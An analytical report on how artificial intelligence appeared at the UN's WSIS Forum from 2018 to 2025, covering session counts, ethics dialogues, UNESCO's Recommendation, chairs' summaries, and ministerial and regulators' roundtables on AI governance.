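# Artificial intelligence at the WSIS Forum, 2018–2025: policy sessions, workshops and outcomes

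## What is the WSIS Forum, and what do its documents record?

The WSIS Forum is a yearly United Nations meeting in Geneva on how digital technology can serve development. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, hosts it and organises it with UNESCO (education, science and culture), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNCTAD (trade and development). For most of a week, ministers, regulators, company staff, academics and campaigners sit on panels and run workshops on many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). Participants do not negotiate or vote on a final text, so most of the evidence for what they said comes from documents that the ITU publishes afterwards. These documents differ a good deal in who wrote them.

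### The two summits and the yearly Forum

The WSIS Forum takes its name from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which Tunisia first proposed in 1998 at a conference of ITU member states. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2001 and split the summit into two phases. According to the ITU's history of the process, delegates met in Geneva from 10 to 12 December 2003 and in Tunis from 16 to 18 November 2005. The ITU's *WSIS Background* gives attendance as 11,000 in Geneva and more than 19,000 in Tunis.

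The ITU's *World Summit on the Information Society Outcome Documents* (2006) collects the summit's four texts: a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action from Geneva, and a Commitment and an Agenda from Tunis. The Geneva texts set the aim of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society" and laid out a programme of work. In Tunis, the delegates wrote in the WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) that it was time "to move from principles to action", and they turned to financing, Internet governance and follow-up.

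The programme of work consists of eleven Action Lines. The ITU's online copy of the Plan of Action lists them as the role of governments and others in promoting digital technology (C1), infrastructure (C2), access to information (C3), capacity building (C4), confidence and security (C5), the "enabling environment" of law and policy (C6), applications such as e-health and e-agriculture (C7), cultural and linguistic diversity (C8), media (C9), ethics (C10), and international and regional cooperation (C11). The wording is broad. Under C4 of the WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003), governments are to build digital technology into curricula and teacher training. Under C10, everyone involved should protect privacy and personal data and prevent abusive uses. Neither line names a particular technology, so both can apply to technologies that came later.

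The Forum began as a way to continue work on these lines. After Tunis, a United Nations document records, the ITU, UNESCO and UNDP were responsible for organising meetings on how to "facilitate" them. UN agencies took charge of individual lines, such as e-agriculture for the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and media for UNESCO. From 2006 to 2008 the agencies held a cluster of meetings in Geneva each May. They then agreed to hold the events in a single week and open them to everyone, as the ITU's *Open Consultation Meeting on the 2009 Cluster of WSIS Related Events* (2008) shows. The week of 18 to 22 May 2009 was the first called the WSIS Forum, according to the ITU's *WSIS Forum 2009*. In December 2015 the General Assembly asked for a Forum every year until 2025. The ITU called the last two of these the WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event (2024) and the WSIS+20 High-Level Event (2025).

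Speakers at the Forum often refer to other UN processes. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for 2030 that UN members adopted in September 2015. None is specifically about digital technology, and in the same year UN agencies drew up a matrix linking each Action Line to the goals it might advance. Organisers use the matrix to tag their sessions with the goals they see as related, but the tags are not evidence that anyone measured a benefit. The Internet Governance Forum, a separate yearly UN meeting for discussing Internet policy, also grew out of the Tunis Agenda. AI for Good, the ITU's summit on uses of AI, has been held yearly since 2017 and ran alongside the WSIS Forum in 2024 and 2025.

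The newest of these is the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. The CSTD's *Report on the progress made in the implementation of the outcomes* (2025), a background paper from the UN commission that reviews WSIS each year, lists the compact's five objectives, which cover digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and rights-respecting online space, data governance and the international governance of AI.

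### How a programme comes together

The ITU starts an Open Consultation Process months before each Forum. Governments, companies, universities, civil society groups, technical bodies and international organisations can propose a theme, a workshop or an exhibition stand through an online form or at a meeting. The process for the March 2018 Forum began in September 2017, ran through five phases and drew more than 250 submissions, according to the ITU's *WSIS Forum 2018 Outcome Document* (2018). The ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019* (2019), a working paper on the next year's consultation, reports more than 300 submissions and includes over 460 pages of annexed contributions. The 2025 consultation drew more than 200 submissions.

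Some submissions are general suggestions. Others are what the ITU calls "binding requests" for a session or a stand, so a good part of the programme exists because some organisation asked for a slot. A rise in the number of sessions on a subject therefore shows that more organisations wanted to present on it, but it is weaker evidence of what governments wanted, since governments are only one group of applicants. Geography also matters when reading these counts. The ITU notes that about half of the submissions from Western Europe come from the headquarters of international organisations, and several contributors to the 2019 consultation asked for grants to bring people from poorer countries to Geneva.

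A High-Level Track for ministers, regulators, ambassadors and heads of organisations runs alongside this "Forum Track". In 2018 its panels were called High-Level Policy Sessions, and 14 were held over two days. They later became Leaders TalkX. The ITU's *WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event 2024* (2024) lists 14 of these, and there were 13 a year later. Civil society, academia, business and the technical community nominate the moderators, called High-Level Track Facilitators, who come from outside government. In 2018 they included staff of the Internet security firms Symantec and Cloudflare, the National University of Singapore and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE.

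The stakeholder labels are not always consistent. Five of the 14 moderators of 2018 have different labels in the outcome document and in the ITU's *WSIS Forum 2018* (2018), the brief on the high-level track. For example, Natalia Vicente of ESOA, a satellite operators' association, is listed under the technical community in the outcome document and under civil society in the brief.

Speakers often answer questions set in advance rather than face cross-examination. Some of these questions invite self-praise. In 2018, for example, the head of Poland's communications regulator was asked why he "put so much effort into innovations". Partner countries also get their own speaking slots. The United Arab Emirates, a "Platinum Partner" in 2018, spoke in the opening ceremony and supplied the Forum's chair. South Africa, a "Gold Partner" in 2025, gave a keynote and also supplied the chair.

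The main kinds of session are these:

| Session type | Who runs it or speaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic workshop | An organisation that applied for the slot | *Universal Design as a Mechanism for Sustainable Development*, by a Norwegian university college (2018) |
| Country workshop | A government or national body presenting its own work | *Iran National Activities towards the Information Society* (2018) |
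| Action Line facilitation meeting | The UN agencies in charge of the line | FAO and ITU on e-agriculture (2018) |
| High-level dialogue | Senior speakers on a single theme | *An End to Electronic Waste* (2018) |
| High-Level Policy Session, later Leaders TalkX | Ministers, regulators and heads of organisations, with an outside moderator | *Bridging Digital Divides* (2018) |
| Ministerial roundtable | Ministers and their deputies | More than 60 took part in 2018 |
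| Regulators' roundtable | Heads and staff of national regulators | About 50 took part in 2025, the first year it met |

The names of session types change from year to year, and by 2025 the programme also had "partner's insights", "country's insights", special tracks and knowledge cafés. These changes make it risky to compare one type of session across the whole period.

### What each document is worth as evidence

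The longest publication is the outcome document, a compilation of session reports. In a disclaimer at the front of the 2018 edition, the ITU says that session organisers supplied the reports and that it takes no responsibility for them. The ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025) opens with nearly the same words. Any recommendations at the end of a workshop report are therefore the organiser's. The other panellists may not have approved them, and the audience did not vote on them.

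The documents are lightly edited. On the 2018 contents page, the entry for an e-health meeting still has "Need to be found" next to the agencies' names, and the 2025 edition has "Draft" on its cover. The contents pages are still a decent record of each session's title and organisers, because an organiser has little reason to get those facts wrong.

The ITU's totals for sessions and participants vary within the 2025 edition. The introduction gives "around 200" sessions, while a passage five pages later gives "nearly 250", including exhibitions, ceremonies and social events. The ITU first reports over 11,000 participants from 160 countries, on site and online combined. It later reports over 11,000 from 169 countries on site, with many more online, but this count also covers AI for Good. Percentages based on these totals are therefore unreliable.

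The high-level brief is a better source for what governments themselves said. In 2018 it consisted largely of speeches, each under the speaker's name, and the ITU's *High-Level Outcomes and Executive Brief* (2025) still prints them. The speakers submit the texts, so a speech in the brief is good evidence of the position a minister wanted on record, but it is not a transcript. The 2025 brief prints only "[MISSING STATEMENT]" in the space for the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. Its entry for Mozambique's minister, from a Leaders TalkX panel, is a set of bullet points under the three topics of a different session, the ministerial roundtable. Only the recordings, which the ITU keeps, can show what somebody said aloud.

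The 2025 brief also contains unsigned summaries of the ministerial and regulators' roundtables. These attribute requests to "several ministers" without naming them. One recommendation is that the ITU should keep its leading role in the WSIS process. Ministers may well have wanted that, but the ITU published the brief and would benefit from the recommendation, and readers cannot check which ministers supported it.

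The ITU's *High-Level Track Facilitators Session Summaries* (2025) collects the moderators' signed accounts of the 13 Leaders TalkX panels, written under a common set of headings. The moderators rarely attribute a view to a speaker, so one person's opinion can appear to be the whole panel's. For example, Amrita Choudhury, of the organisation CCAOI, reported that her panel "agreed" that government alone could not drive digital transformation. Marc Rossell, Andorra's minister for digital transformation, had made the same point in almost the same words in his speech, which the brief prints. The other panellists may have agreed with him, but the only record of this is Choudhury's summary.

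The Chair's Summary describes the whole week on behalf of the country chairing the event. The ITU's *Chair's Summary* (2024), issued for Switzerland on the last day, presents the discussions "as objectively as possible from the Chair's perspective". South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, chaired the next year's event. His *Chair's Summary* (Malatsi, 2025) is partly in the first person but stays close to the Swiss text in places. Both summaries call for more "digital diversity" in the cultural sector, and both report that training for individuals has advanced while institutions lag behind. Malatsi attributes the second point to "this year's deliberations". Participants may have repeated it, but the overlap makes his summary a poor guide to what was new in 2025. The summary was also meant to inform the General Assembly's twenty-year review of WSIS, more so than workshop reports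 were. In *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes* (2025), the ITU announced that the Chair's Summary would feed into the review along with the event's other outcomes.

Fewer accounts come from organisations other than the ITU. The Geneva Internet Platform's *WSIS Forum Summary Report* (2018) came out three days after that year's Forum and draws on the platform's own session reports. This makes it a useful check on the ITU's accounts, although the platform was itself involved in the Forum. It co-organised a workshop there, as did ICANN, which coordinates Internet domain names and supported the report.

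Governments did not negotiate any of these publications, and this is the main difference between them and a resolution of the UN General Assembly. Diplomats revise a resolution through successive drafts before the member states adopt one text. The resolution that concluded the twenty-year review had reached a fourth revised draft by 13 December 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the final version, resolution 80/173, four days later, by consensus according to the ITU's *2nd Meeting of the Open Consultation Process* (2026). Such resolutions do not, as a rule, legally bind states, but a government could oppose a sentence in the draft before adoption, and other governments can quote the adopted sentence back to it afterwards. A minister had no comparable chance to oppose a sentence in a workshop report, and quite possibly never saw it.

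## How did AI enter the Forum's agenda between 2018 and 2023?

AI became a regular subject at the WSIS Forum in 2019. The outcome document for 2018 lists two sessions with AI in the title, and the one for 2019 lists 14. The number then fell for three years, during two of which the Forum was online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and rose to 12 in 2023. Workshop organisers and UN agencies ran most of these sessions. Ministers and regulators said much less about AI, in one case even when asked about it.

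### How many sessions named AI

The table counts every session whose title on the contents page includes artificial intelligence, AI, machine learning or "autonomous and intelligent systems", which is IEEE's term for AI. The totals are approximate because some contents pages repeat titles or merge two into one. High-level dialogues also have their own column.

| Year | AI-titled sessions | All sessions listed (approx.) | AI-titled high-level dialogues | Gaps and oddities |
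|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 95 | 0 of 4 | At least two AI sessions are missing from the list |
| 2019 | 14 | 138 | 2 of 6 | The ITU's own total is over 300 sessions |
| 2020 | 7 | 126 | 2 of 6 | The two AI dialogues are missing from the list and from the 7 |
| 2021 | 5 | 124 | 1 of 4 | One AI session appears twice; counted once |
| 2022 | 3 | 110 | 1 of 7 | A workshop on "AIoT" is not counted |
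| 2023 | 12 | 145 | 0 of 6 | The ITU's own total is around 250 sessions |

Sessions with AI in their titles rose from about 2% of the listed programme to 10% in one year, fell below 3% in 2022, then rose again to about 8%. The numbers are small enough that three or four organisers could change them.

The jump in 2019 is also a little smaller than it looks, because the ITU's contents page for 2018 leaves out two sessions that the Geneva Internet Platform drew on, one about AI's economic impact and the other about AI and blockchain.

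Titles are a rough guide to content. In the ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019 Outcome Document* (2019), the report of a dialogue on indigenous languages concludes that AI should "serve all languages" and that language technology needs to become cheaper to develop. The count does not include that session. The ITU's *WSIS Forum 2020 Outcome Document* (2020) lists a workshop by the CMAI Association of India that counts only because its title includes AI in a long list of technologies, between blockchain and virtual reality. The 2021 count includes a workshop with nearly the same title.

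### 2018: AI inside other subjects

None of the 14 High-Level Policy Sessions in 2018 had AI in its title. Three were called *Bridging Digital Divides*, which suggests that senior speakers came to talk about unequal access to digital technology. In a speech published by the ITU, Masahiko Tominaga, Japan's vice-minister for policy coordination, reminded the Forum that half the world's people were still offline. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent a short message about Internet access that did not mention AI.

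The ITU ran both AI-titled sessions that year. One presented its AI for Good summit, and the other was about machine learning for 5G mobile networks. The most substantial discussion of AI ethics was probably in IEEE's workshop *Achieving the SDGs through Ethically Aligned Design*, which isn't in the count because its title doesn't mention AI. "Ethically Aligned Design" is IEEE's name for its guidelines on building autonomous and intelligent systems. The Geneva Internet Platform drew on this workshop when it reported that AI systems should be consistent with human rights and values. It added that governments could help through policy and regulation, but that other groups also needed a say.

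The platform reported from the session on AI's economic impact that AI would raise productivity faster than anything before it, and that governments should design policies to shape who receives the gains, or inequality would grow. Its summary includes no details of these policies and no figures for the productivity forecast.

The platform found "a greater emphasis" in 2018 than at earlier Forums on big data, automated systems and AI as means of reaching the SDGs. By its account, the 2017 discussions were about how developing countries could use big data and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that send and receive data). In 2018, participants also discussed automation's effect on jobs and the risks of AI systems that make decisions on their own. The platform reported a general consensus that AI would play an "inevitable and crucial role" in achieving the SDGs. Most participants had come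 to a conference on technology for development, so the consensus is unsurprising and is weak evidence that AI would play that role.

### 2019: two dialogues on ethics and trust

The Forum held two consecutive high-level dialogues on AI on the afternoon of 10 April 2019. UNESCO very probably organised the first, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, since the session report in the ITU's compilation frames the debate around "UNESCO's mandate" and recommends UNESCO's publications. The debate started from a preliminary study by COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. The study's six main concerns included gender bias, automated journalism, the erosion of critical thinking in schools and the use of AI in democratic processes.

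The session report quotes ten people, none of whom spoke for a government. They came from IEEE, the OECD, a UN panel's secretariat, COMEST, campaign groups and companies, and two were young researchers or students.

Speakers had different ideas about what should restrain the companies that build AI. Mei Lin Fung, co-founder of People Centered Internet, argued for laws, saying that companies could otherwise sacrifice reliability and safety. Salma Abbasi, who runs the eWorldwide Group, wanted companies held accountable and called the matter urgent. Monique Morrow of the VETRI Foundation proposed an "AI Hippocratic Oath", modelled on the one doctors take. Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's managing director, thought engineers should offer technical solutions and explain them to politicians, industry and the public.

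These proposals are quite different, since a law also applies to people who wouldn't take an oath seriously. The conclusions mostly favor voluntary measures, recommending a move to practice through "soft governance mechanisms", meaning standards and principles such as those of IEEE and the OECD. They also call for minimum ethical standards for everyone who develops or uses AI, on the grounds that the technology crosses borders, but don't specify who should write or enforce them. Fung's call for laws appears in her quotation, but the conclusions contain no similar call.

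Katie Evans, a philosopher working on AI ethics, argued at the session that data can show a lot about how the world is but very little about how it ought to be. She said that if systems decide what people may do next based on what they have bought, where they have been and whom they know, the past starts to limit the future. She wanted to preserve "the freedom to surprise algorithms". The session's conclusions repeat her point about data almost word for word and infer from it that human agency must come first. That seems right, but it leaves open which decisions people should keep and which they can safely hand over.

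On poorer countries, the session concluded that the most vulnerable people should become producers of AI and "not just consumers", and that the media should cover AI work from the global South. No organisation took on a task or a deadline. The only concrete request was for the Forum to take up AI and sustainable development in 2020 and to have AI analysed under every Action Line. The ITU instead gave the 2020 Forum a theme about digital transformation and partnerships, and the number of sessions with AI in their titles halved.

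The ITU appears to have run the second dialogue, *What would it take to trust AI?*, since the only item under "key achievements" promotes its AI for Good summit, which the ITU says produced more than 30 projects in 2018. The ninety-minute panel covered privacy, transparency, child protection, cybersecurity, and peace and security. Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's Secretary-General, said that safe and trusted AI would take "unprecedented collaboration" between government, industry, academia and civil society.

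Nora Mulira, a commissioner at Uganda's communications regulator, said that developing countries had come late to building AI but were a market for it, and could use that position to be heard wherever AI was discussed. This gives countries without large AI companies some leverage, but a single small market has little, so several countries would probably have to act together. The session report has nothing on how they might do that. The panel concluded that the debate should move out of boardrooms and expert meetings to include "each and every person", and it asked for a closer look the following year at what AI could do for developing countries.

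### What officials and workshop organisers said in 2019

Again, none of the 14 policy sessions in 2019 had AI in its title, but one was now called *Ethical Dimensions of Information and Knowledge Societies*. All 14 moderators summed up their panels at the closing session, which *WSIS 2019* (2019) describes on Digital Watch, the Geneva Internet Platform's observatory. The moderator of the ethics session, Jabu Mtsweni of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, reported that technology had to be explainable to people, human-centric and "gender conscious". In Digital Watch's account, the only moderator who named AI was Valrie Grant, head of the firm GeoTechVision, who listed it as a trend along with 5G, the Internet of Things and smart cities.

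One of the questions prepared for Marcin Cichy, the head of Poland's communications regulator, opened with the public debate on AI and other emerging technologies and asked how he would shape the digital future. His answer, as the ITU printed it, discusses building broadband networks, fair competition, 5G and the difficulty of defining the Internet of Things, but does not mention AI. The omission was reasonable for a telecoms regulator in 2019, since he had powers over networks and probably none over AI.

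Karachalios spoke about AI at length in the same opening segment. He saw great promise in it for humanitarian relief and the SDGs, but also problems of systemic risk, privacy, data ownership and declining trust. To address these, he proposed public debate about values, as well as guidelines, standards and certification. He was partly describing the work of his own organisation, IEEE, which writes standards and was also one of the Forum's sponsors.

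The ministers met in a closed roundtable. One of their two guiding questions mentioned AI as part of a "fourth industrial revolution" that might open a new digital divide, but the published summary covers digital skills, cyberattacks, accessibility and the usefulness of the Forum. The clearest sign of government activity on AI that year came from the WSIS Prizes, for which the public votes online. Singapore's data protection and media authorities won the ethics category for their AI governance initiatives.

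Workshop organisers chose narrower questions. The programme in Digital Watch's *World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) 2019* includes three that differ in kind, each an hour and three-quarters long:

- *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence: How to allocate liability between the stakeholders?* was about law. If an AI system fails to stop an attack, or causes damage itself, its developer, its seller and the company using it can each blame the others.
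- *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in the Digital World: Moving from Principles to Practice* used IEEE's vocabulary, and its subtitle is close to what Karachalios had said in the ethics dialogue, that it was "time to pass from principles to action".
- *Towards an Inclusive Future in AI*, on the last day, took up the question of who takes part. A workshop earlier in the week had linked data privacy to the diversity of the engineering workforce.

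The high-level dialogues called for accountability in general terms but largely did not address liability rules, which are one of the main ways a legal system provides accountability.

### 2020 to 2022: the pandemic, and fewer AI sessions

The 2020 Forum ran online from June to September. Four organisers ran the workshops with AI in their titles: the consultancy RegHorizon covered business views of AI governance, the mobile operators' association GSMA covered big data, Women in AI covered equality, and an Indian institute of technology covered voice devices for people with dementia. The ministers' roundtable was about broadband, and none of its guiding questions mentioned AI.

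Both high-level dialogues on AI that year were about health. UNESCO ran one on global cooperation in using AI against COVID-19, and the ITU ran the other, *Ensuring Trustworthy Healthcare in an AI World*, on 8 September. According to the ITU's outcome document, some panellists at the second dialogue admitted that AI was playing only a limited part in the response to the pandemic. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, suggested that this was because there were no historical data on COVID-19 from which a system could learn. He also thought that the biggest obstacle to regulating AI was understanding it, and said his government had gone to the University of Oxford for help.

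Petra Wilson, a lawyer who heads the consultancy Health Connect Partners, questioned the usual demand for transparency. She said full details of how an algorithm works would not help her much or make her trust it. She wanted to know which data a system uses, why, for how long and who else receives them. This distinction is useful for patients, who can act on information about data use. Regulators still need to know how the algorithm works, because a system can be open about its use of data and still give wrong diagnoses. In its conclusion, the panel called for AI that is "transparent and traceable" without separating the two kinds of information.

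The panel named an existing joint group of the ITU and the World Health Organization as its follow-up. Thomas Wiegand, a professor in Berlin, chaired the group, which was developing a standard way to test AI for diagnosis and treatment decisions. The organisers wrote "N/A" under new announcements and commitments. They concluded that developing nations must be part of the discussion, although the five people they quoted were Zhao, Al Olama, Wilson, Wiegand and a Polish government representative.

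That same afternoon, the moderators reported on their policy sessions. Giacomo Mazzone of the European Broadcasting Union stressed the need for regulatory frameworks for AI, and Digital Watch's *Outcomes of the high-level policy sessions and conclusion of highlevel track* (2020) continues that "an international treaty on AI is needed". It does not outline what the treaty would contain or name a government that offered to propose it. Another moderator, Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce, spoke of AI and blockchain as tools for recovering from the pandemic and making public institutions more efficient.

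The number fell again in 2021. The ITU's *WSIS Forum 2021 Outcome Document* (2021) lists one high-level dialogue on AI, *AI Readiness Check*, whose subtitle mentions policy impact, opportunities and challenges. The smaller sessions included one on fair AI in the gender track and another on AI's role in dealing with pandemics. The report of the opening ceremony lists AI ethics among the emerging trends and suggests "emerging technology and the ethics" as a subject for the next Forum. The theme for 2022 was instead well-being, inclusion and resilience.

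The ITU's *WSIS Forum 2022 Outcome Document* (2022) lists only three sessions whose titles mention AI. According to its *Webcast Archive*, the ITU organised one of them, a high-level dialogue on taking AI "from the lab to the real world" in support of the SDGs. The other two, a workshop on responsible AI and a meeting on Action Line C10, were about ethics. The count excludes a workshop on "AIoT", the combination of AI and the Internet of Things, which covered carbon neutrality and wildlife conservation.

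The pandemic filled the programme with remote schooling, telehealth and connectivity, and organisers had good reason to propose those subjects. The decline therefore does not indicate a general loss of interest in AI.

### UNESCO's Recommendation at the Forum

UNESCO was the most persistent organiser of sessions on AI ethics, because it facilitates Action Line C10 and was working on its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. In November 2021 its member states adopted the Recommendation, which sets out principles and policies for governments but does not legally bind them.

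The Forum's programmes follow UNESCO's work on the Recommendation fairly closely. In 2019 the ethics dialogue discussed the COMEST study and "possible recommendations". The 2020 list has no UNESCO meeting on C10, only the dialogue on COVID-19. In May 2021, according to the opening ceremony's report in the ITU's compilation, UNESCO was "currently working on" the text, and that year's C10 meeting was about young people's approaches to the ethical problems of AI. After the adoption, the C10 meetings were on "implementing ethical AI globally" in 2022 and on moving from principles to practice with the help of the Recommendation in 2023.

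UNESCO therefore used the Forum first to discuss the subject and later to promote a finished text. Of the earlier sessions, the 2019 dialogue most resembled a consultation, because it covered whether ethical AI means different things in different regions and who should take part in the conversation. However, the drafting took place at UNESCO. The dialogue's report contains no draft wording, and the speakers did not choose between options.

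### 2023 and generative AI

The Forum of March 2023 was the first after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the number of sessions with AI in their titles rose from three to 12. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, accounts for little of the increase. Only one session title in the ITU's *WSIS Forum 2023 Outcome Document* (2023) mentions it, that of a session by the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) on how IT professionals could make generative AI serve society. The consultancy EY ran a session on governing "general purpose AI", a broader term for models that can do many different tasks. ChatGPT may also have influenced World XR's session *Will AI Destroy Your Job?*, although people at the Forum had worried about automation and jobs since at least 2018.

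Most of the other sessions covered subjects that would have fitted an earlier programme. Slovenia, whose digital minister chaired the Forum, presented AI-powered educational materials. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs asked how to assess online government services in an era of AI, and other organisers took up local government, ethical design and climate change in Africa. There were also fewer AI sessions than in 2019 (12 compared with 14), when few people outside the field had heard of generative AI. ChatGPT may have encouraged more organisations to apply with an AI subject, but it is not possible to tell from the session titles.

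One of the 12 sessions was the Action Line meeting on capacity building, *Understanding AI powered learning: Implications for developing countries*, held by the ITU and the International Labour Organization's training centre. It is the only AI session in the six years whose title pairs education with developing countries. Its title suggests that the subject was AI as a teaching tool rather than training people to build or regulate AI. Another session, the ITU's *AI for Good* on 16 March, released a report on the UN's AI activities in 2022, according to the ITU's *Summary of Session* (2023). The agenda also covered AI work at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Bank.

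The increase did not extend to the senior part of the programme. For the first time since 2018, none of the high-level dialogues had AI in its title. Forty ministers and deputies met in three groups, on the SDGs, the coming Global Digital Compact and the uses of outer space. About 50 ambassadors discussed the compact and the twenty-year review of WSIS at their own roundtable, which did not list AI as a topic either.

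## What did the 2024 and 2025 events say about governing AI?

The number of sessions with AI in their titles rose from 12 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Ministers, regulators and the two countries that chaired the events also said more about AI than before. They largely agreed that poorer countries lack the data, institutions and legal powers to govern AI. But most of their recommendations were about which UN bodies should host the discussion, and hardly anyone backed a promise about AI with money or a deadline.

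### More sessions, and more governments running them

The counting rule is the same as for earlier years. The 2024 figures come from the ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2024), an online schedule, and leave out meals, receptions and yoga. The 2025 figures come from the contents pages of the ITU's outcome document. The two lists differ slightly in what they include, so the small rise in share from 2024 to 2025 means little.

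| Year | AI-titled sessions | All sessions listed (approx.) | Share | AI-titled high-level dialogues | Gaps and oddities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 175 | 15% | 0 of 2 | "FAINANCE for GOOD" is not counted |
| 2025 | 33 | 180 | 18% | 0 of 10 | A session by Jamaica's National AI Task Force is not counted |

The session on AI in finance ran in both years but counts only in 2025 because its organisers added "Harnessing AI" to the title that year. Such changes have little effect compared with the rise in the share from about 8% in 2023.

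AI had also become a regular subject for many applicants. At least eleven organisers, including UNESCO, the consultancy EY, the International Labour Organization and Latvia's mission to the UN, ran a session with AI in its title in both years. Governments ran or co-ran five of the AI sessions in 2024 and at least six in 2025, some of them to showcase their own work. In a slot for the event's partners, the United Arab Emirates presented its journey towards becoming "the world's first AI-native nation", in the words of the ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2025).

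The record of what people said in these sessions is incomplete. On the ITU's *Session Outcomes* page for 2024, only 12 of the 27 sessions with AI in the title have a report. The 15 without one include the session on AI regulation, one on AI in online government services and one on African knowledge as a source for AI governance.

### A week shared with AI for Good

The Forum shared its week with AI for Good in both years, so the largest attendance figures cover two events. The Swiss Chair's Summary, which the ITU published, gives more than 8,000 participants for 2024, including 2,000 online. The ITU reports just over 4,000 for the WSIS event alone. Switzerland gave a figure of more than 7,000, apparently also for the WSIS event alone, in a document that the ITU (2024) circulated to its Council.

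The 2025 total of over 11,000, which South Africa's minister Solly Malatsi repeats in the Chair's Summary published by the ITU, likewise covers both events. Three months earlier, the organisers expected a little over 4,000 people at the WSIS event, according to a slide in the ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 4th Meeting Multistakeholder Open Consultation Process* (2025). Attendance there may have been higher than expected, but the 11,000 figure does not measure interest in the WSIS Forum.

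On 29 May 2024 AI for Good held an AI Governance Day, the UN's first. The event was not in the WSIS Forum's programme, but the Forum held nine of its 27 AI-titled sessions that day. People who wanted to discuss AI governance had to choose between the Forum's sessions and Governance Day, which was more prominent but not part of the WSIS process. The Swiss summary includes little of what speakers said at Governance Day. Its main conclusion from the day is that AI governance is often presented as new when people already discuss it across WSIS meetings. The session counts support this for 2024, but much less for 2022, when three sessions had AI in their titles.

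### The Swiss chair's warning about too many processes

Switzerland, represented by Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, devoted a section of its summary to AI and discussed it in most of the others. According to the summary, recent debate had centred on managing risks, from unspecified long-term dangers to immediate ones such as inequality, job losses, effects on teaching and market monopolies.

The Swiss proposed to start from the functions that governance should perform, such as spreading benefits, protecting data and reducing misuse, and then to choose approaches that fit them. This order is sensible because a country worried about monopolies needs competition law, while one worried about deepfakes needs rules for platforms and perhaps for the makers of AI models. However, the summary does not match any function to a law or an institution.

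Companies train AI models on large collections of text, images and other data, so peoples whose language and history are scarce in digital form will be poorly represented in the training data. The Swiss concluded that the heritage of such peoples could then disappear from the "global knowledge codified by AI". They wanted AI to reflect the traditions of developing countries in particular, many of which cannot yet build models from their own data, so they asked for AI governance to be tied more closely to the SDGs, with more attention to capacity building.

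The summary also claims that AI can contribute to all 17 goals and that a week of use cases "demonstrated" this. It cites more than 400 UN use cases in a report released at AI for Good. A list of projects shows that agencies are trying AI in many fields, but not that the projects worked or that AI did better than a cheaper alternative would have.

The Swiss reported a gap in institutional capacity, and Malatsi did the same a year later. The gap matters for AI because if a trained official changes jobs, the ministry needs a budget, a legal mandate and other staff to carry on the work.

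The most original part of the summary is the Swiss warning about "governance inflation". The Swiss saw no shortage of AI governance initiatives and thought that their growing number could make policy worse. A large country can send a delegation to every meeting, but a small or poor one may have only a few diplomats in Geneva to cover all subjects, so each new process makes it more likely that others will write the rules without it.

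Switzerland proposed using the WSIS Forum and the Internet Governance Forum as "convergence points" where small delegations could find everything in one place. This would help if other processes then closed or merged, but the summary does not name any that should. It instead calls for strengthening the existing forums and using them to carry out the Global Digital Compact, which UN members were still negotiating. Switzerland was also co-hosting one of the two forums.

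The summary does not attribute its points to speakers, so readers cannot tell how many participants shared the worry about inflation. Outside coverage adds little. *WSIS+20 Forum Event Takes Stock of Key Trends*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), takes its main points from the Chair's Summary. Some civil society groups put their own views on record. At the ITU's invitation, the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) sent the chair a statement calling for renewed work under the Action Lines, based on international cooperation.

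### Ministers on AI and the ITU's role

Ministers discussed AI briefly at their 2024 roundtable. The ITU published six conclusions from the roundtable, one of which mentions AI as a new technology that the twenty-year review could add to the WSIS outcomes. The other five are mostly about the lasting value of WSIS.

The ITU's summary of the 9 July 2025 roundtable reports that some ministers described national AI strategies, and that the group saw uses for AI in public services, industry and preserving languages. Ministers were also concerned about fairness, transparency, deepfakes and fraud. The summary's firmest statement is that AI-powered cyberattacks "necessitate rules-based regulation".

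That statement is not among the roundtable's ten recommendations. Only one of the ten mentions AI, alongside 5G, quantum computing, the Internet of Things and space technologies. It encourages governments and others to work together, using the ITU's "coordination role" and its expertise in standards and technical assistance, so that these technologies bring innovation and fair access. Another recommendation is that the ITU keep its leading role in WSIS. A government could accept both without changing its own AI policies.

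The ITU has an obvious interest in such requests, and Malatsi's account gives another reason for caution. He says ministers "supported a draft recommendation" on the ITU's role in coordinating cooperation, so they were responding to an existing text, and he does not say who drafted it. The ministers may have agreed with all of it, but their support shows less conviction than if they had proposed it themselves.

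The summary reports "unanimous support" for continuing the WSIS process. It lists the ITU's leadership separately, as a request from "ministers", and does not call it unanimous, though it records no disagreement about the ITU. Who leads has some practical importance because the UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose head, Amandeep Gill, spoke on a Leaders TalkX panel that week. The ministers asked that the Global Digital Compact be aligned with WSIS to avoid duplication, which would favour the bodies already running WSIS.

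### Regulators on their missing powers

At the Forum's first Regulators Roundtable, on 8 July 2025, regulators explained more clearly why AI is difficult to govern. About 50 attended, most of them presumably from telecoms authorities, since the discussion was about the future of "ICT regulators". Many said they worked under outdated laws. Legislatures are slow to revise these laws, so regulators often lack clear authority over AI, data governance and new kinds of company.

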